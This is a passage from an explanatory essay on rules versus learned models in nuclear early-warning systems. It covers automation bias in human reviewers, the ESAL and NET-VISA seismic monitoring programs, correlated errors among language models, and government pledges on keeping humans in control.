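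People are also worse at noticing things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in 100 did. They had grown used to answering "no" and stopped looking sooner.

Exercises can supply the missing experience, but if every exercise contains an attack, crews learn that a screen full of missiles means an attack. The training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar fault. Exercises for warning crews should therefore include convincing false attacks, in proportions crews can't predict.

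### Reviewers in simulated crises

The European Leadership Network tested some of these ideas in two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through an imagined crisis. Saltini brought together scholars, analysts, defence practitioners and people from industry from the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The participants had to respond to an adversary they believed was using AI in its nuclear command systems or other tools.

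Many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and data analysis, partly because AI gave them more information than they could absorb in a crisis. Others, notably younger ones, tended to trust the AI's output. Participants were also more willing to accept the AI's advice when it matched what they already believed.

That last tendency could make a reviewer nearly useless in a crisis. A leader who already expects an attack would readily accept a warning because of that expectation, and then feel even more certain without having any new evidence. The participants' remedy was to keep separate warning systems.

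These qualitative observations show how informed people may reason, but they cannot establish how often officers would trust or reject a machine, or whether age was the cause. Workshop participants also know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

### How much protection a reviewer adds

People have contributed information that no warning computer had, such as Khrushchev's whereabouts in 1960 and Petrov's idea in 1983 of what a real attack would look like. A rule-based system could use such information only if someone had already written rules for it. This is the best argument for human review, and it is strongest when a rule matches wrongly and the rules alone cannot detect the error.

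Reviewers can also reject correct information from a machine. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft. The official American investigation made the narrower finding that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In both accounts, the crew's expectation of an attack outweighed accurate information from their own equipment.

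*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that governments should estimate the value of human review instead of assuming it. It proposes using an event tree, a diagram from reactor safety. The tree follows an initial error through a series of safeguards and assigns each safeguard a probability of failing. Automatic correction and a human check of the source data would be separate branches. The paper suggests, as one possible goal, keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year.

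The reviewer's error rate is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose a system produces one serious false warning a year and automatic checks let 1% of such warnings through. If the reviewer also accepted 1% of those, a false warning would pass both checks about once in 10,000 years. But the warnings that get past automatic checks are likely to be the most convincing ones. If the reviewer accepted half of them, one would pass both checks about once in 200 years. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational failures, so the precise result of an event tree could easily depend on a guess about the reviewer.

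### Changes that have worked in tests

Most of the obvious remedies for automation bias, such as adding a second person or a reminder to verify, did little in Skitka and Mosier's experiments. Better machines may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

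Tests support four other changes, though no test used nuclear warning crews. One is training about specific errors, which led Skitka's participants to follow about a third fewer wrong instructions.

Reviewers can also be made to think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of doing this, such as asking people for their own decision first or making them wait for the AI's, with 199 participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who received the advice with a simple explanation. They also liked these designs less, which matters if officers can switch them off. For missile warning, one analyst could judge the raw satellite and radar data before learning what the rules had concluded. This would take some time, but the software could run while the analyst worked.

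Hospitals have also had some success with separating serious alerts from minor ones. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction rules. The first displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the second displayed them all alike. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. Doctors at the first hospital accepted all of the most severe alerts, but only because the software would not let them continue otherwise. Nuclear warning systems already grade their conferences by severity, so the remaining gain might come from holding fewer routine ones.

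Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. Warning crews could practise this way at the start of a shift, with a mixture of real launches, simulated attacks and false alarms.

Practice sessions could also provide the number missing from the event tree, the rate at which crews accept convincing false warnings. If crews rejected all of 60 such warnings, the rate would probably be below about 5%. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 warnings, all rejected. Planting false attacks in the live system without notice would be reckless, but crews could face them safely in a separate training centre. They would know that nothing on the screen was real, but not whether the scenario contained an attack or a false alarm.

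## What changes when learned models replace the rules

Missile-warning data are secret, so outsiders cannot use them to compare rules with learned models, but they can make the comparison in seismic monitoring for nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) collects data from a worldwide network that had 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Software turns the signals into a list of events, which analysts then correct. Researchers can judge both rules and models against the corrected list.

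### From detections to events

An earthquake or underground explosion sends out several kinds of wave, including P waves, which compress the rock and arrive first, and S waves, which shear it and arrive later. If P waves travel at 8 km per second and S waves at 4.5, and they arrive 39 seconds apart, the event was about 400 km from the station. Software at the data centre records a detection whenever the recent strength of a station's signal exceeds its longer-term average by a fixed ratio. This is a threshold rule much like Rule 1 in the toy warning system.

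The hard part is association, which means deciding which detections at different stations came from the same event. As many as 90% of detections are false. With five detections at each of ten stations, there are 15,000 ways to choose one detection from each of three stations, and nearly all of them are meaningless. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) explains that an event typically needs support from at least three stations because a single detection gives little information about where a wave came from. This requirement is a form of *k*-out-of-*n* voting.

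Around 1990 the US defence research agency DARPA paid for the Intelligent Monitoring System, which gave this job to an expert system called ESAL. Beall, Dashiell and colleagues (1991), in *A Knowledge-Based System to Support Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Verification*, describe how it worked:

1. ESAL proposed an event from a few detections that could have had the same source.
2. It predicted when waves from that event should have reached other stations and looked for detections that matched.
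3. It added the matches, recalculated the location and removed any detections that no longer fitted.
4. It repeated these steps until the event stopped changing, and kept the event only if enough detections supported it.

Under one of ESAL's 250 rules, if the P and S waves at a station arrived so close together that the event must be nearby, but the calculated location was far away, ESAL could not use either detection to locate the event. Other rules let it temporarily assign a doubtful detection to two possible events, so that an early mistake did not leave a later event without its evidence. Users could also adjust more than 200 parameters without changing the code. ESAL always combined its if-then rules with ordinary probability theory, which it used to calculate the confidence that each detection belonged to an event.

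ESAL went into continuous use in November 1990. In its first ten weeks it formed 3,889 events from 64,572 detections, and an analyst reviewed every one.

The Norwegian seismic centre NORSAR checked a full week of ESAL's output by hand. *An evaluation of the performance of the Intelligent Monitoring System* (1993) reports that of the 569 events ESAL declared, 451 were acceptable, 9 were badly misplaced, 105 were false and 4 were unclear. ESAL missed 29 events for which it had enough detections, about 6% of the real events. That figure leaves out events that the detection software had not picked up well enough.

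NORSAR thought new rules could remove many of the false events. Forty-two had implausible measurements that a rule could detect. Another 15 lay close to a group of sensors that was working normally but had recorded nothing. NORSAR warned that such rules needed careful testing because they might also reject real events. It considered missed events a more serious problem than false ones, since busy analysts were unlikely to find an event the software had not listed.

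### A probabilistic model of the same signals

A newer program, Global Association, has done this work in Vienna since 2001 with only minor changes. It divides the Earth's surface into cells, tries combinations of detections for each cell, and resolves overlaps using rules and many hard-to-tune parameters. One rule counts an Sn wave, a type of S wave, only if the station also recorded the matching P wave, Pn. The rule is usually sensible because Pn arrives first, but it can exclude a real Sn if the detection software missed the Pn.

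That happened with a small event north of New Zealand in March 2009. The nearest useful station had an Sn detection but no Pn. Global Association did not use the Sn detection and placed its closest event several hundred kilometres away. An analyst later found the missing Pn in the recording and added it by hand.

Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013), in *NET-VISA*, replaced such rules with a probability model. Their program looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections, using Bayes' rule:

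P(events, given the detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections, given the events).

The first term on the right describes how often and where events happen and how large they are. The second describes how likely each station is to detect each kind of wave from a given event, how accurate its measurements are, and how often it records noise. People chose the structure of the model, including the physics of how waves travel. The program took about an hour to estimate most of the numbers from 8,313 events that analysts had reviewed over two and a half months.

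NET-VISA gives each possible event a score, which compares the probability that the event happened with the probability that its detections are only noise or echoes. Stations that recorded nothing also affect the score. If a nearby station detects 95% of events of that size at that location but recorded nothing, its silence multiplies the odds of the event by about 0.05. The analysts in Norway had wanted a new rule for this case, but NET-VISA applies the same reasoning to every station without needing a separate rule.

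It also accepted the Sn detection from New Zealand, because missing a Pn is unlikely but possible. It still placed the event more than 200 km from the analysts' location, but much closer than Global Association did.

The table compares the two programs with the analysts' lists. An event is "unmatched" if a program reported it but the analysts did not list it.

| Period | Missed by Global Association | Missed by NET-VISA | Unmatched, Global Association | Unmatched, NET-VISA |
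|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, March 2009 | 30% | 12% | About half | About half |
| 27.5 hours after the Tohoku earthquake, March 2011 | 31% | 20% | 38% | 2% |
| Three months from June 2012 | 25% | 14% | 52% | 50% |
| July 2018 to July 2019, in operation | 30% | 14% | 56% | 53% |

Arora and colleagues based their claim that NET-VISA cuts misses by about 60% on the first comparison, which they ran themselves. In the three-month test, run by the data centre, misses fell by 45%, from 1,977 to 1,084. The 45% figure is safer to rely on because the centre had not built the model and the sample was nearly ten times as large. In the later operational results, misses fell by about 55%.

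Most of NET-VISA's gain over Global Association came from events with little evidence. In the 2009 test, both programs found every event that had stations all around it. When the stations lay mostly to one side, Global Association found 49% of events and NET-VISA found 77%. NET-VISA may have done worse on very deep earthquakes, but the test contained too few to tell. If it did, perhaps the reason was its assumption that events were equally likely at every depth down to 700 km.

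The analysts' lists are an imperfect standard. A denser American network recorded 132 events in the continental United States during the same week. The analysts in Vienna listed 3% of them, and NET-VISA found 14%. Some of the NET-VISA events missing from the analysts' lists were therefore real, so the table overstates its rate of false events.

Global Association detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests from 2006 to 2017. NET-VISA is better at finding smaller events, which matters for catching a country that tests in secret, but nobody has measured either program against a known secret test.

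Since January 2018, analysts have reviewed Global Association's events first, then extra ones from NET-VISA. In 2025 a working group of the treaty's member states approved a larger role for NET-VISA, in which analysts would start from its list. CTBTO presents this as a major advance, but the approval does not mean the change is complete.

### Why missile warning is different

NET-VISA's model assumes about 110 seismic events a day, and analysts correct the software's output daily, so there is a steady supply of checked examples. At 200 rocket launches a year, a missile-warning model would need about 40 years to collect as many launches as NET-VISA had events in its training data, and none of those launches would be a nuclear attack.

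The analysts also have time. The automatic lists come out one, four and six hours after the signals, and the analysts then review them before publication. About half the events on the lists match nothing in the final version, but these mainly make extra work for the analysts, who have to delete them. A missile crew might have a few minutes, and other people could already be preparing to act in that time.

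Unlike an earthquake, a government hiding a nuclear test or planning an attack might try to avoid detection. An attacker could learn which kinds of launch a model handles badly, or study the satellites for years and choose a flight path that has few similar examples in the data.

The comparison also doesn't show how well a neural network would do. NET-VISA is a learned model, but its structure comes from seismology and a specialist can read its parameters. One parameter might be the probability that a station in Australia detects a P wave from a certain distance. In a large neural network, millions of parameters act together and few have a meaning that anyone can state. NET-VISA is therefore good evidence for combining uncertain reports by probability, but much weaker evidence for replacing written knowledge with patterns in data.

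### Confident answers from thin data

Unlike a rule set, which can report that no rule fits, an ordinary learned model calculates an answer for any input it can process.

Suppose engineers train a simple model to recognise launches from how long a heat source lasts. The training data contain rockets that burned for one to five minutes and flashes that lasted less than ten seconds. The trained model calculates the log-odds of a launch (the natural logarithm of its odds) as 0.2 × (duration in seconds − 30). A source that lasts 40 seconds gets log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88%. A forest fire that lasts an hour is unlike anything in the data, but it gets log-odds of 714, higher than any of the rockets, and the computer will display its launch probability as 100%.

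Rule 1 in the toy system would also mistake the fire for a launch. But an engineer can read "at least 20 seconds" and ask what else stays hot that long, while the model's 100% looks like strong evidence. The problem is harder to see in more complicated models. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in 2015 that image-recognition networks could label patterns meaningless to people as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network can become almost fully confident far from its training data.

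Even NET-VISA has weaknesses of this kind, and its designers listed several. The model assumes that a station's chance of detecting an event stays constant. After a very large earthquake, the ground remains noisy for days, and most stations may fail to detect even a magnitude 6 aftershock. A model that learned from quieter months would count the missing detections as evidence that the aftershock did not happen. NET-VISA missed 20% of events after the Tohoku earthquake, compared with 14% in ordinary months. But Global Association also did worse after the earthquake, so the missed aftershocks may have been hard for any method.

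Places without earthquakes matter more for a test-ban treaty. NET-VISA gives 99.9% of the weight in its location model to places near past events and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over the Earth. Without that 0.1%, the model would start with a probability near zero for an explosion in a quiet region.

Whether the allowance is large enough depends on the strength of the signal. The program scores events on a logarithmic scale and keeps any that score above zero. North Korea's 2013 test scored 821.5, and its unusual location lowered its score by only 12.7 points. The small event near New Zealand scored 16 after losing about 10 points for its location. In the quietest places where NET-VISA reported events in 2013, the loss was about 24 points, so the same faint signals from such a place would have scored about 2, just above the cutoff. This comparison is rough because the figures come from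 different versions of the program, but a country that wanted to cheat would have good reason to choose a small explosion in a quiet place.

Engineers can add a check for unfamiliar inputs, much as one extension of ripple-down rules flagged values outside the range of past cases. A missile-warning model could send such inputs to an analyst instead of giving a probability. But someone has to decide which measurements to compare and how far they can differ from past cases before the input is flagged. A check on duration would catch the hour-long fire but miss a two-minute fire, even if its colour or movement was unlike any rocket's.

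### What retraining costs

Retraining saves people from writing each correction as a rule. NET-VISA's operators used to re-estimate many of its parameters every week from the latest 60 days of analysts' work. If a station became noisier, the updated model would give its data less weight without anyone having to notice the cause. This would appeal to an organisation that had to change thousands of rules a year, as Digital did with XCON.

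Analysts still had to review and correct each day's events before the model could learn from them. People also chose the 60-day period, after tests in which they weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false event. That weighting has much the same effect as a threshold in a rule, and a different ratio might have led to a different model.

The data centre has since moved towards less frequent retraining. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) describe a program that would learn its parameters from about five to ten years of data and then use them for a year or longer. They expect more consistent results. However, the program would probably respond more slowly to changes at individual stations. Stable parameters also make testing easier, because engineers can examine one version thoroughly before it enters service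 instead of checking a new one every week.

Engineers have a harder time choosing which cases to retest after retraining a model than after editing a rule. With an edited rule, they can see what changed and start with the cases it affects. Retraining may change every parameter slightly, so any past answer could change and engineers have to rerun every stored case.

Learning from corrected output can also preserve a model's mistakes. If analysts start from NET-VISA's list, they will delete its false events but may never notice some of its misses. The next version will then learn from records that lack those events. Suppose the model finds 60% of small events in one region and analysts recover a quarter of the rest. The next training set will contain only 70% of these events, so the model may underestimate how often they occur there. Analysts can limit the problem by still searching with a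 separate program, such as Global Association, or by comparing their list with those of denser regional networks.

Testing took much longer than training. The NET-VISA project began in 2009, analysts started using its results routinely in 2018, and the member states' working group approved it as the analysts' starting point in 2025. This took 16 years, even though people correct most errors before publication. Nuclear forces would have reason to take at least as long, though they might hurry for fear of falling behind a rival.

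### Whether different models can check each other

One response to confident errors is to run several models and act only when they agree. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and Knight and Leveson's separately written programs often made the same ones. The recent evidence on learned models comes mostly from language models, which many companies train separately but on overlapping text.

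*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. The two models in a pair often chose the same wrong answer. Two related models from the same company did so on 97% of such questions, and two models from different companies, Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, did so on more than 99%. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, so replacing a weak checker with a better one could make it less independent of the model it checks.

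*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern when it tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one. If the 15 had been independent and each right only 80% of the time, their majority would have been right about 99.6% of the time.

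Some of the shortfall against the best model may come from giving weaker models an equal vote. An engineer with reliable test results could use only the best model, but in missile warning nobody would have results from real attacks to show which one that was.

Confidence does not separate shared errors from correct answers either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested one OpenAI model and three Anthropic models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When the OpenAI model and an Anthropic model gave the same wrong answer, each tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample is small, and one comparison, based on only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant. Flawed questions may also explain some of the agreement.

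Engineers who want to use one model to check another therefore need to measure how much their errors overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a useful measure:

shared-error rate = P(both wrong with the same answer) / P(at least one wrong).

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases and at least one is wrong on 19%, so they give the same wrong answer in at most about 5% of the cases where at least one is wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 6% of all cases and never otherwise err together, at least one is wrong on 14%, and the rate is 43%. In a system that reports only "attack" or "no attack", two models that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer.

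Missile-warning models might share fewer errors than language models do if they used different sensors. But if two teams trained models on the same few thousand recorded launches, the models would lack examples of the same weapons. Both might then fail on a new missile, even if the teams had worked independently and chosen different kinds of network.

A learned model and a rule set may check each other better because they come from different processes. The seismic data centre tested this by giving two analysts 116 events that the NET-VISA model had found but that were missing from three days of finished work. The analysts judged 42 of them to be real, which meant that both the older program and the human reviewers had missed them.

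The two programs still share a weakness, because both start from the same automatic detections. In the three-month test, 340 real events had too few of these detections for either program to match. These events made up about a sixth of Global Association's misses and nearly a third of NET-VISA's. Better association could not have recovered them, but a third program that worked directly from the original recordings might have found some.

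### Rules around a learned model

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, whose article is the source of the view that SIPRI reports, expected governments to prefer rules where a mistake could be catastrophic. The slow adoption of NET-VISA supports this, at least for organisations in no great hurry. They also thought governments would be more tempted to automate if they feared losing their ability to retaliate. The countries whose leaders would have the least time to catch an error may therefore be the least cautious.

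Saltini went further in the 2023 European Leadership Network report and called for a moratorium on high-risk AI models in NC3, which would give researchers time to find failures in less dangerous settings. Its scope would depend on which models count as high-risk. A ban on all models with learned parameters would cover NET-VISA, whose workings specialists can inspect, while a ban on opaque neural networks would not. A definition based on a model's role might work better, because a network that suggests which satellite images an analyst should look at first poses a different risk from one that determines whether the analyst sees a warning. Other governments would also find any moratorium hard to verify because they cannot inspect the software.

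Supporters of learned models usually propose using them to help people. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help commanders make better decisions but must never make those decisions for them. The seismic results make it plausible that AI would help with warning, because a model that combines weak signals well could detect a missile earlier or detect one that fixed thresholds would miss.

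Engineers can also combine the two by letting rules limit what a model may do. The main arrangements protect against different errors:

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes an alert and rules can block it | A confident false alarm that breaks a known condition | The model misses an attack, or the rules block a real warning |
| Rules raise an alert and the model can comment but not cancel it | A model that would dismiss a real attack | The rules' own false alarms still reach the crew |
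| The model searches for events that the rules missed | Gaps and overly strict thresholds in the rules | Both use the same faulty detections |

Engineers can prove that a system will follow a blocking rule whatever the learned model's output, a guarantee that no amount of testing can provide for the model alone. For example, a rule might forbid an alert to national leaders without reports from both a satellite and a radar. The rule has to read the sensor reports directly, because the proof provides little assurance if the rule relies on the model to determine whether radar has confirmed the launch.

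Limits can also reduce a model's performance, as the seismic programs show. The data centre has criteria for how much evidence an event needs. According to *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (2023), NET-VISA performed better than Global Association but formed some events that did not meet these criteria, and applying them to its output reduced its performance. Rules strict enough to stop a model's worst errors will probably also discard some of its best results.

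For nuclear warning, the third arrangement seems the best place to start. The existing rules would keep working, and the model would send its extra detections to analysts as prompts to look again, but could not raise an alert. This could still do harm if the prompts were so frequent that analysts ignored them, or so persuasive that they stopped checking. Both effects can be measured in exercises before anyone connects the model to a live system.

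### Where governments stand

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises cover different steps between warning and launch. Britain, France and the United States said in a joint paper in 2022 that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could include early warning. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed only that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise while using a learned model to select which warnings its leaders see.

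India took a position close to the American and Chinese one on 19 October 2026. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India's delegate, Manish Tewari, told a UN committee that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*, he also said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". His statement does not rule out learned models in warning systems. Russia has been less explicit in public.

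In late 2025, the UN General Assembly made a broader request, calling for people to keep control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The opponents included Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against the resolution.

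The American, British and French votes need not mean those governments have dropped their earlier promise. The resolution covers whole communication systems, in which computers already perform many tasks, and governments may have objected to its wording or to outside scrutiny of their forces. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, and this one will have little practical effect if six nuclear-armed states reject it. A more general resolution on military AI passed on the same day by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among those opposed.

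The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without consensus, as UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026) notes, so it produced no agreed commitment on AI in nuclear systems. The two previous review conferences, in 2015 and 2022, also failed to agree on a final document.

Talks between the United States and China have moved faster on AI in general than on its nuclear uses. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports a September 2026 proposal for the two countries to set up an alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security. Such a channel could help if a faulty model caused a false warning, but only if the government that received the warning knew that software was to blame. In 1979 and 1980, officers needed several minutes to establish that much simpler systems had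 caused false warnings.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened a centre on AI and security in the summer of 2026, with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Its director, Robin Geiss, told reporters in October that AI was entering early warning and many other areas, which made it hard to say when people would lose control. The institute planned a new forum on military AI and voluntary guidelines for companies. Neither would require a government to disclose what its warning software does or whether any part of that software uses models learned from data.
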